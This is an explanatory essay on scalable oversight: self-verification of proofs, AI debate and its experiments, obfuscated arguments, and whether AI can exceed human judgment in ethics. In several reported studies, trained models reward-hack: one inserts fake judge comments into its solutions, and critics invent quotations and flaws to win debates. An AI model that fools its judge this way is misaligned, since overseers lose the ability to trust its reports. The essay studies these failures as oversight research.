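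Later results are less negative. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' written reasoning and found that a range of open models corrected them, including models without special training in long reasoning. But a planted error is probably easier to notice than one that follows from the model's own misunderstanding. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the benefit depends on the task, and that models can assess whether an answer meets explicit requirements. A model might therefore notice that a treatment plan breaks a dosing rule it knows, but not that its diagnosis is wrong. Small models seem to gain least. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that they failed to improve themselves even with access to reliable outside information.

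### Training a model to grade its own proofs

Developers have since trained models to find their own mistakes. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, which a program like Lean can't check. Before the training, a model assessing its own proof tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

Mathematicians graded a sample of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and Shao and colleagues trained a verifier model to predict the grades. But the verifier could earn its reward by giving a bad proof the right grade, even if the faults it described were invented. So the mathematicians also graded the verifier's critiques, and another model learned from those grades to judge whether the faults were real.

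The researchers then trained a model to write a proof and assess it. Its reward was

0.76 × the proof's grade + 0.24 × the accuracy of the self-assessment

with the trained verifier supplying the grade. A model that writes a fatally flawed proof and admits it can earn 0.24, and one that calls the same proof complete earns nothing. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The model does best by finding and fixing faults before it finishes.

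The outside signal came from the mathematicians' grades, which an automatic procedure replaced in the last two rounds of training. Many runs of the verifier looked for faults in a proof, and further runs judged whether each fault was real. This resembles amplification, because checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 of 120 points, while the best human participant scored 90. The mathematicians only had to recognize good proofs, not write them under contest conditions, so the result supports Shah's suggestion that a system trained on people's evaluations can surpass what people produce.

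*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows what self-critique can miss. The system was built from three versions of one NVIDIA model and entered in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. It used no formal proof checker, and much of its training material came from another AI. It wrote 384 proofs for each problem and accepted a proof only if all 16 of the models' judgments gave it full marks. If none passed, it revised the best ones.

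The official human graders gave the system 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal. Its own verifiers put the score at about 32, and so did a separate jury of models that graded the proofs afterwards. The difference came entirely from two problems, for which the human graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute it to "a shared blind spot" when models check proofs. The error was small, but it showed up only when humans graded the proofs.

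### Giving the critique to a person

A person can also use an AI's critique to judge an answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes human trials from 2022 and 2024 in which AI critiques helped reviewers find flaws in summaries and in code that models had written, though the critics also reported problems that didn't exist. The 2022 work found that larger models were better critics, but their answers were also harder to criticize. Whether critiques stay useful as models improve depends on which effect is stronger.

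When most answers are sound, a critic's false alarms can outnumber the real mistakes it finds. Suppose 10 of 100 discharge plans contain a dangerous mistake, and a critic flags 8 of them along with 18 of the 90 sound plans. Only 8 of the 26 flagged plans are dangerous. If a doctor can check each complaint in a minute, she can quickly catch most of the mistakes. If she can't check the complaints and believes them all, she rejects 18 sound plans to stop 8 dangerous ones.

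### How debate should work

Debate gives the critic an opponent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the following game:

1. Two copies of an AI system, Alice and Bob, see a question and each state an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner's gain is the loser's loss.

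Developers would train the system on many such games against itself, as AlphaGo Zero trained on Go. After training, a user could ask for an answer without running a debate. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, honesty is the best strategy, because an opponent would expose a lie.

One of Irving and colleagues' examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. The judge can't count them all, so she asks Alice to split her answer. Alice says there are 95 up to 500 and 74 above it. Bob knows the upper half has only 73, so he points to it. Alice splits that half into 37 up to 750 and 37 above, and Bob points to the upper part, which has only 36. The range halves each time, so after about ten splits one number is left, perhaps 901, which Alice has to claim is prime. The judge finds that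 901 is 17 × 53, and Bob wins. If Alice had told the truth, her count would have been correct for every half Bob challenged.

To settle the dispute, the judge only has to check Alice's additions and test one number. For primes up to a billion, about 30 splits would be enough. The debate stays short because the debaters choose and follow just one of a very large number of possible lines of argument.

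Irving and colleagues generalize this by modeling the human judge as a fast program and assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power. A model that imitates the program can answer only the questions the program can, though it may avoid the program's random errors. A model that proposes answers for the program to check can also solve problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as a Sudoku. Each further round of argument extends this to harder questions. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes (the class PSPACE). One such problem is perfect play in Go with a limit on turns.

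This argument describes what perfect debaters could do with a judge who never errs on the final step, and Irving and colleagues call it an analogy. It also required an enormous amount of computation from the honest debater. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed rules under which an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, even if the dishonest one uses far more. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that, in theory, a judge has to read very little of a debate. These results reduce the work for the honest debater and the judge, but they don't show whether people judge the final step well.

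### When the judge lacks information

Most early debate experiments hid information from the judge. In the reading-comprehension tests, the debaters have read a long story and the judge sees only the passages they quote. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer.

Some of the first trials of debate failed, but others found that it helped. In 2024 Khan and colleagues reported that debates between stronger AI models made weaker judges more accurate, and that making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy further. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a similar gain from training debaters against each other on the same kind of question.

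The setting favored debate in two ways. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrank when the judge could read the story, so some of the benefit came from finding quotations rather than better judgment. The researchers also often made the single adviser defend a wrong answer half of the time. A method can beat such an adviser and still be no better than no advice.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore also compared debate with a judge who answers alone. The AI judges were weaker than the debaters, and the tasks included mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate still beat consultancy, but by smaller margins. When judges had the same information as the debaters, they didn't consistently do better with debate than by answering alone.

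Elasky and colleagues looked for the condition that separates the successes from the failures. In their version, a strong model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether it is right. They compared this with a setup that has no critic, where the model that wrote the solution defends it. They scored each judge on how well it recognized both right and wrong solutions. The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two.

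The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge tested its claims instead of summarizing them. Judges then accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the condition is easy to check beforehand if some correct answers are available.

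### What happens when models train to win

In these tests the models were usually not learning from the judge's verdicts, so they could not discover the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques, and it received a higher reward for them when the judge rejected the solution. The judge never changed and never saw the correct answers.

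| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, after reading the solution | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The judge could solve only 66.7 percent of the problems itself, so both models trained on its verdicts became better at mathematics than the judge. Most of that gain didn't require debate, but adding the critic closed 45 percent of the remaining gap to the model trained on correct answers.

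Kenton and colleagues consider the second effect of debate more important. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Late in training, almost all of its solutions contained fake comments from the judge or the critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. A hospital with no correct answers to check the model against couldn't tell when to stop training, so it would benefit from a method whose accuracy doesn't fall as training continues.

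The critic also tried to fool the judge. Without a length limit, it won almost every debate with long critiques, so the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think that without such limits, debate training will usually teach a model to exploit the judge. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference, since it got more reward for attacking them. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The researchers could tell that the word limit worked because they had correct answers to check against, but a hospital without such answers would have to guess whether a limit was working.

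It isn't clear how much of debate's benefit comes from the competition between debaters. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those that scored best with a judge. On coding and formal-proof problems, selecting solutions this way lowered their accuracy, and adding a critic reduced the loss. But selecting the strongest critiques gave no detectable benefit over using ordinary ones. The test covered only 28 questions, and the researchers think the critic's training might matter on harder ones. So far, there is more evidence that giving the judge a critique helps than that honesty is the best strategy when both debaters play perfectly.

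### Human judges

Debate is meant for human judges, and trials with people show modest gains. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate improved accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 15.2 points among people with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7 points among skeptics.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Each participant chose between two statements, saw either an AI debate or a single AI adviser, and then chose again.

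| What people saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One adviser arguing for one statement | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, with votes combined by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The debates took people from worse than chance (50 percent) to somewhat better than chance, but more than 40 percent of their answers were still wrong. Letting a group vote on its answers after the debate helped further, presumably because voting removed random errors, while having people discuss their answers added nothing. People were also right more often when they were confident. Among judgments made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74 percent were right, compared with 61 percent of all judgments.

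AI judges did less well. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Most other changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Training at scale would require replacing people with cheaper AI judges, which may lose the benefit of debate.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI debaters argue about who committed the crime in detective stories with known solutions. In some debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy or repeated reference to the first piece of information. The tricks shifted the verdicts of 369 people by 8.6 points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Ordinary rhetoric might have less effect, because the researchers had kept only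 debates in which the trick moved at least one AI judge.

Only 30 percent of the people who saw a trick could tell which side had used it, and those who could were less likely to choose that side. Speaking order had a larger effect. People were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. People who cited physical evidence for their decision were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. This doesn't prove that pointing people to the evidence would help, since careful readers may notice it anyway.

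One response is to have judges decide only whether one specific claim holds. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) uses this approach for answers too hard for the evaluators to assess as a whole. This should leave less room for style to influence the verdict. It also returns to debate's original assumption that people are reliable on small steps. Liu and colleagues' participants had to weigh a whole case, so their results don't show how often people go wrong on a step as small as testing whether 901 is prime.

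### Arguments that hide their flaw

The debate about primes ended with a simple check because Bob always knew which half of the range Alice had miscounted. The main objection to debate is that a dishonest debater can build what researchers call an obfuscated argument, in which nobody, including its author, can find the false step.

In a standard example, Alice claims that a number is prime. Suppose the number is 8051, and she splits her claim into three parts: it has no factor from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60 and none from 61 to 89. (If a number isn't prime, it has a factor no larger than its square root, which is about 89.7 for 8051.) The third part is false, because 8051 is 83 × 97, and Bob can find that quickly. But suppose the number is the product of two enormous primes and Alice splits her claim into 1,000 ranges. A quick test can prove that the number isn't prime, but no known method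 for ordinary computers finds the factors in a reasonable time. Bob knows that one of the 1,000 claims is false but not which one. If he picks at random, he picks a true claim 999 times out of 1,000, and Alice wins.

The judge can't reject every argument with too many steps to check, because an honest Alice might also need 1,000 steps. A dishonest Bob could then insist that one of the steps was false but that he couldn't find it. Without a quick test to settle the dispute, the judge couldn't tell which of them was honest. This could happen with an argument that a drug is safe, if it relied on a thousand small claims about trials and side effects.

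Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Bob becomes an "estimator", who gives each step a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice, the "prover", picks the step where she thinks his estimate is most wrong, and the debate continues there. Bob can give each of the 1,000 ranges a probability of 99.9 percent. Alice doesn't know which range is false either, so she can't pick one where his estimate is far off, and hiding the flaw no longer wins her the debate.

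In return, an honest Alice has to make stable arguments, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the steps don't change the conclusion. A diagnosis that rests on five independent tests, and would stand if one of them were wrong, is stable. A true claim may lose if its only known argument is a long chain of steps. Suppose a conclusion needs 1,000 steps to be true, and Bob gives each a 99.9 percent chance. If he treats the steps as independent, he gives the conclusion only a 37 percent chance, even if every step is true.

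Guan and Hou also assume that the claim can be split, in a reasonable number of stages, into claims that a trustworthy judge can check, and that Bob responds to Alice's strategy as well as possible. To see whether training achieves this, they trained two copies of a model with a billion weights on reading comprehension, with larger AI models checking the final claims. The two models exploited weaknesses in the estimates or settled into uninformative play instead of learning to argue truthfully.

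Guan and Hou argue that the cause is a mismatch between the theory and what training can achieve, not only the models' size. But results from models this small are weak evidence for that explanation. Even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The experiment shows that good incentives in theory don't guarantee that models will learn to follow them, but it doesn't refute the theorem.

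### When the judge and both debaters share an error

Debate can correct a judge's mistake only if a debater knows better and the truth can persuade the judge. Suppose the judge and both debaters wrongly believe that a symptom is harmless. Neither debater will mention it, and the judge will send the patient home. If one debater knows the symptom is dangerous, he will still lose unless he can lead the judge to a smaller question on which she isn't mistaken. If he loses, training will teach him to stop raising the point. Even a perfect debate therefore produces only the conclusion the judge would reach after hearing the best arguments, and that conclusion may be false.

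Adding judges helps only if their errors differ. In *SLMJury* (2026), AI models judged whether answers were correct, both alone and in juries. The best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61 percent of the time, barely beating the best single judge at 89.55 percent, because the strongest judges made mostly the same mistakes. Debate among the judges did no better than the strongest judge alone.

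Carro and colleagues found a similar difference between panels of identical and varied AI judges. They instructed some judges on each panel to start with a true belief and others with a false one, then had them read a debate and discuss the question. In panels of three copies of one model, outvoted judges who were right gave up the right answer 26 percent of the time, while outvoted judges who were wrong adopted it 18 percent of the time. In seven-judge panels drawn from several models, the figures were 11 and 28 percent, and discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent. The five models in this test probably learned from much of the same text, so varied panels could still share false beliefs that are common in it.

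Irving and colleagues' comparison with Go shows how debate can avoid the judge's errors. They describe AlphaZero as a debate in which the rules of the game replace the human judge. Both players can misjudge a position, but the final score doesn't depend on what they believe. Outside Go, debaters can reveal evidence, which Irving and colleagues require to be something that can't itself be a lie. In the hospital, this could be the records of earlier patients who had the symptom and died after going home. A debater could overturn the myth by pointing the judge to a few of these cases, but without the records he would have only his word against something everyone believes.

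## What exceeding human judgment means in ethics and philosophy

A hospital's records may show that patients with a certain symptom died after going home, but no record shows whether the hospital was right to give its last intensive-care bed to a young patient instead of an old one. On questions like this, developers have nothing like a biopsy or a Lean proof with which to train an AI or confirm that it judges better than people do.

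### Learning philosophy by watching philosophers

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes on the Alignment Forum, asked in a 2018 comment on Shah's *Future directions for ambitious value learning* whether an AI that observes people trying to solve philosophical problems could learn to solve them better than people do.

An early program called MedEthEx simply imitates an ethicist's judgment. According to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, a medical ethicist trains it on cases such as a patient who refuses treatment. For each possible response, she rates how much is at stake for four duties (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just), then says which response is right. The program searches for a rule that explains all her verdicts and applies it to new cases, so at best it approximates what she would advise. It also can't learn from two ethicists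 who disagree, and ethicists disagree even about general principles. Averaging their verdicts would reduce random errors, as it does for diagnoses. But if two camps hold different principles, the average is only a compromise, which need not be closer to the truth than either view.

Dai considered an easier goal, in which an AI learns only to leave people's own moral and philosophical thinking alone. But if many AIs work for different owners, a person's AI also has to protect her from manipulation by the others. It can't block every argument that reaches her, so it has to tell manipulation from honest discussion. Dai thought an AI that could do this would be only a small step from one that could help with philosophy directly. Shah agreed that the problem seemed hard and that nobody had tackled it yet.

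### Whether a best correction exists

Christiano thought progress in cognitive science was more likely to show that the question of what a person really wants "wasn't well defined" than to answer it. This goes further than Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem, which shows that behavior can't reveal a person's true goal but doesn't rule out that she has one.

In the comments under *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah tried to answer a similar objection, that people contradict themselves and so may have no true utility function. He suggested imagining a ranking of all possible sequences of actions, taking the best one and finding a utility function that makes it optimal. Lukas, a commenter, replied that ranking the sequences would take many hard judgment calls, and he expected people always to worry about being mistaken by "a standard that we cannot properly describe". Shah agreed that he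 was assuming a best error model exists, but said it need not be independent of human judgment.

If the best error model depends on human judgment, it may also depend on whose judgment it is and what that person has heard. Shah thought that two people could end up with different considered goals if each heard a different convincing moral argument. Lukas agreed, though he hoped that the order of arguments would rarely change what he cares about most. Suppose two doctors hear different arguments, reflect for years, and settle on different views about whether a family may override a dying patient's wishes. An AI could then improve on each doctor's judgment by her own standard, but no single answer would be an improvement by both standards.

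Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, accepts much of this in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). He doubts that there is one correct way to extend current moral practice to a question like whether to use pigs in medical experiments. People may still want an AI to extend it their way. He therefore asks for "human-like" philosophy, the kind that people would endorse on reflection, and admits that different people might endorse different kinds. On this view, an AI could still exceed a person by reaching the answer she would eventually endorse, either sooner than she would or in cases too complicated for her to follow.

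### Four standards, and a judgment that meets them all

Without ground truth, one can still ask whether a judgment has the features that good judgments usually have. The judge might have more information than other people, treat equivalent cases alike, ignore irrelevant differences in wording, and still accept the judgment after reflection. A judgment can have all four features and be wrong. For example, a hospital committee might always put patients with intellectual disabilities last for a scarce kidney machine because its members believe that these patients' lives are worth less.

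| Standard | A mistake it could expose | How the committee meets it |
|---|---|---|
| More information | Refusing disabled patients because of a false belief that the machine doesn't help them | The members know all the survival rates, and their rule doesn't depend on them |
| Consistency across equivalent cases | Treating one disabled patient and refusing another in the same condition | They put every disabled patient last |
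| Indifference to irrelevant wording | Answering differently when someone asks whom to refuse instead of whom to treat | They give the same ranking however anyone asks |
| Endorsement after reflection | Following a rule that they would reject if they thought about it | They think about it and approve, because they find only arguments that share their belief convincing |

Reflection could even make the committee worse. Philosophers often describe reflection as a search for "reflective equilibrium", in which a person adjusts her general principles and her judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Suppose the one decision the members got right was an exception to their rule, made for a disabled patient they knew and liked. They can remove the conflict by dropping either the rule or the exception. If they are more confident in the rule, they will drop the exception.

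For yes-or-no questions that have right answers, we can calculate how much consistency proves. Suppose we pair questions that have opposite right answers, such as "Should the hospital treat her?" and "Should the hospital refuse to treat her?" A judge who says "no" to both is right exactly once. If she contradicts herself on a share c of the pairs, then

c/2 ≤ her accuracy ≤ 1 − c/2

A judge who contradicts herself on 30 percent of pairs is therefore right on between 15 and 85 percent of the questions. A judge who never contradicts herself could be right on anywhere from none to all of them, so her consistency doesn't show how many mistakes she makes.

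### Models that contradict themselves

Irrelevant changes in wording have often changed language models' moral judgments, sometimes more than they change people's. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with 285 Americans on 22 moral dilemmas. To illustrate one finding, 404 Media describes a person who is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. A model would tend to say no both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping. The human participants showed no such bias toward one answer.

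The models also had a stronger preference for doing nothing than people did. Psychologists call this preference omission bias, and it is harder to count as a mistake because many people believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it. Logic alone shows that saying "no" to both questions about the call is wrong, but calling a preference for inaction an error requires a moral theory. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) makes the more general point that a model with fewer biases doesn't always decide better.

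Newer models still have these problems, but in different forms. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models on twenty dilemmas, using a scale on which 0 means that switching between "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" makes no difference and −1 means that a model always answers "no". Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, scored −0.91. A bias toward the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and the printed order of the answers accounted for the rest. GPT-5.6 Luna seemed almost unbiased at −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, Luna favored whichever label affirmed the question, with a score of 0.42. Claude Opus 5, at its maximum reasoning setting, had only small biases of every kind.

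Huang also found that the models' judgments are fairly stable beneath these biases. Their numerical ratings of each option mostly agreed with the decisions they explained in their own words (median correlation 0.87). Gemini 3 Flash consistently ranked the dilemmas differently from the other models, no matter how Huang asked. These tests can't show whether it was wrong or the other models were.

Irrelevant context can also change a model's answers. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), Shaw, Hahn and colleagues put short passages about everyday experiences, such as a foul smell, before moral questions. Unpleasant passages made a model with 3 billion weights more than 30 points less likely, on average, to choose the clearly better action in simple cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. GPT-4.1, the most capable model in the study,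 showed no reliable change when it judged other people's behavior. Along with Huang's result for Opus 5, this suggests that better models may learn to ignore irrelevant details, which would make them more consistent than people, though not necessarily right.

### Training for consistency

Developers could also train a model directly to be consistent. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, did this with internal coherence maximization, which trains a model on its own mutually predictable labels. They first tested it on Norm Bank, a collection of crowdworkers' opinions about everyday behavior, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. The method's labels matched the crowd's at least 81 percent of the time for all four models. Models trained on these labels did about as well as models trained on human labels.

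The gains varied across the parts of ETHICS, a benchmark based on several moral theories. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, accuracy rose from 65 to 86 percent on commonsense morality, but only from 52 to 60 percent on questions about which of two experiences was more pleasant.

This is good evidence that models learn much of ordinary morality from text. It can't show that they judge better than people, because the answers counted as correct are people's opinions. The Norm Bank paper describes the dataset as a record of what participants thought, not a standard of what is right. ETHICS leaves out cases on which its annotators disagreed, probably the ones where a better judge would be most useful. A model that was right where the annotators were wrong would lose points, and if the kidney committee had labeled the cases, a model that put disabled patients last would score highest.

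Alizadeh and colleagues also used a standard that doesn't come from a crowd, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They checked whether models affirm the same rights for 213 groups of people. The original models failed in 12 percent of cases, their chatbot versions in about 10 percent, and the labels from coherence training in about 4 percent. Consistency helps here because the test is built on the rule that everyone has the same rights. Some of the statements say that a group *has* a right, not that it should have one, so a model could fail by accurately describing a country that denies that right.

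### What ratings of moral advice measure

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), by Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, compared moral advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

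The raters were members of the public, who might miss flaws that an ethicist would notice. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, therefore included academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. They used 20 of Appiah's columns, all published after GPT-4's release, and showed the model one of his replies so that it would write in a similar style. When participants didn't know the source, they chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's 57 percent of the time. The experts chose it 55.5 percent of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, too few to tell whether experts prefer either source.

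Matching the style matters because readers may mistake fluent writing for good judgment. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* gives this explanation for an earlier finding that people preferred GPT-4's moral explanations to those of undergraduates. Knowing the source matters too. In a second experiment by Meincke and colleagues, participants chose Appiah's advice 53.2 percent of the time when they knew who had written it and 46.3 percent when they didn't. The advice was the same, so part of the difference in how people rate a person and a model can come from something other than quality.

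In these studies, readers, including some experts, found advice from GPT-4 and GPT-4o about as useful as a professional's. These ratings don't establish that the advice was right, since readers who share a mistake will prefer advice that repeats it. The ratings also don't measure consistency, because each rater sees a model's answer to only one version of a question. GPT-4o was among the models that Cheung, Maier and Lieder tested, so a model can rival an ethicist in readers' ratings even though its verdicts depend on how a question is worded. Maier warned in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that models are good at giving answers that "superficially appear compelling".

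### Research that no experiment can check

Some research, like ethics and philosophy, is hard to check independently of human judgment. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith considers whether AI systems could do the research needed to make more advanced AI safe. He expects the most success where people can check the work with experiments or formal proofs. He calls research without such checks "conceptual research", whatever kind of thinking it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't fit this definition because experiments could test its predictions. Arguments about how a future AI might behave often do.

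Experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it isn't clear whose judgment an AI should match. Breaking the evaluation into small steps or having AIs debate it may not be enough. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of untrained crowdworkers could assess a new string theory paper this way. He proposes automating the testable research first and using its output to help with conceptual research.

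One commenter objected that ordinary science also depends on conceptual insight. The commenter had found two figures, about 1 and 10 milliseconds, for how long cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both numbers. The commenter thought one experiment had measured something else. Carlsmith answered that if an AI proposed this explanation, scientists could probably test it. The commenter replied that people can check a flaw an AI points out, but not its assurance that nothing is missing.

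If an AI reviews a hospital's consent policy and points out that it ignores patients who can't read, the staff can see the problem for themselves. But if the AI finds nothing wrong, they can't tell whether the policy is sound or the AI has missed the same problems as the people who wrote it.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that using AI to do alignment research could lead developers to release a dangerous system even if no AI is trying to deceive them. Many tasks in alignment research have no clear criteria for success, and human judgment on them is systematically flawed. For example, nobody can safely test whether an advanced AI would cause serious harm if it had the chance, so researchers have to measure substitutes such as honesty and decide how much these reveal. AI systems doing this research could make errors that reviewers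 don't detect, leading to a convincing but wrong safety assessment. The paper doesn't test its argument experimentally, but the argument matches the finding that student models discard their supervisors' random errors and keep the reproducible ones.

### Better reasoning or better persuasion

Optimists think philosophical skill comes with general reasoning. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out that evolution selected people for a general ability to reason, not for true philosophical beliefs, and philosophical knowledge followed. An AI that reasons better than people might gain more of it in the same way. The blogger gives about 60 percent odds that people could, in principle, build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Carlsmith also expects advanced AIs to become capable of good philosophy eventually, but he worries more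 about whether they will be disposed to do the kind that people would endorse.

Bentham's Bulldog describes two ways to encourage this. In one, philosophers grade AIs on their reasoning instead of their conclusions, the best AIs grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on people recognizing better philosophy than they can write, as in Shah's observation about evaluating and producing. The other plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several superintelligent AIs that reason by different rules, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would see which rules work best on checkable questions in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then trust the answers that AIs using those rules give to philosophical questions.

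Shulman's plan would select good methods of reasoning but might not correct a bad starting point. Bentham's Bulldog admits that reasoning may only make a person's beliefs more coherent. The kidney committee could be better than anyone at forecasting and still keep its rule, because no forecast depends on whether a disabled person's life is worth less.

Repeated grading has a different weakness. Graders can reward only what looks like good reasoning to them. Suppose they notice large mistakes but prefer the more fluent of two essays that seem equally sound. As the AIs stop making large mistakes, fluency decides more of the grades, so training rewards it more. AIs that learn to grade from those grades will favor fluency too. Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting conclusions that different AIs converge on, but AIs that learned from the same text may make the same mistake.

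In mathematics, a model that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic learned to fool its judge. They noticed because they had the correct answers. In ethics, nobody has a set of correct answers to check against, so a model that was becoming more persuasive would look the same as one that was becoming wiser.

Asking people more often wouldn't always help. Carlsmith imagines an AI that wants to avoid manipulating someone and considers asking her which kinds of influence she accepts. It can predict that her answer will depend on how it explains the situation. To get her real view, it has to choose a fair explanation, which requires already knowing what counts as manipulation. Simulating what she would conclude after ideal reflection has the same problem, because someone has to choose which arguments the simulated person hears and in what order.
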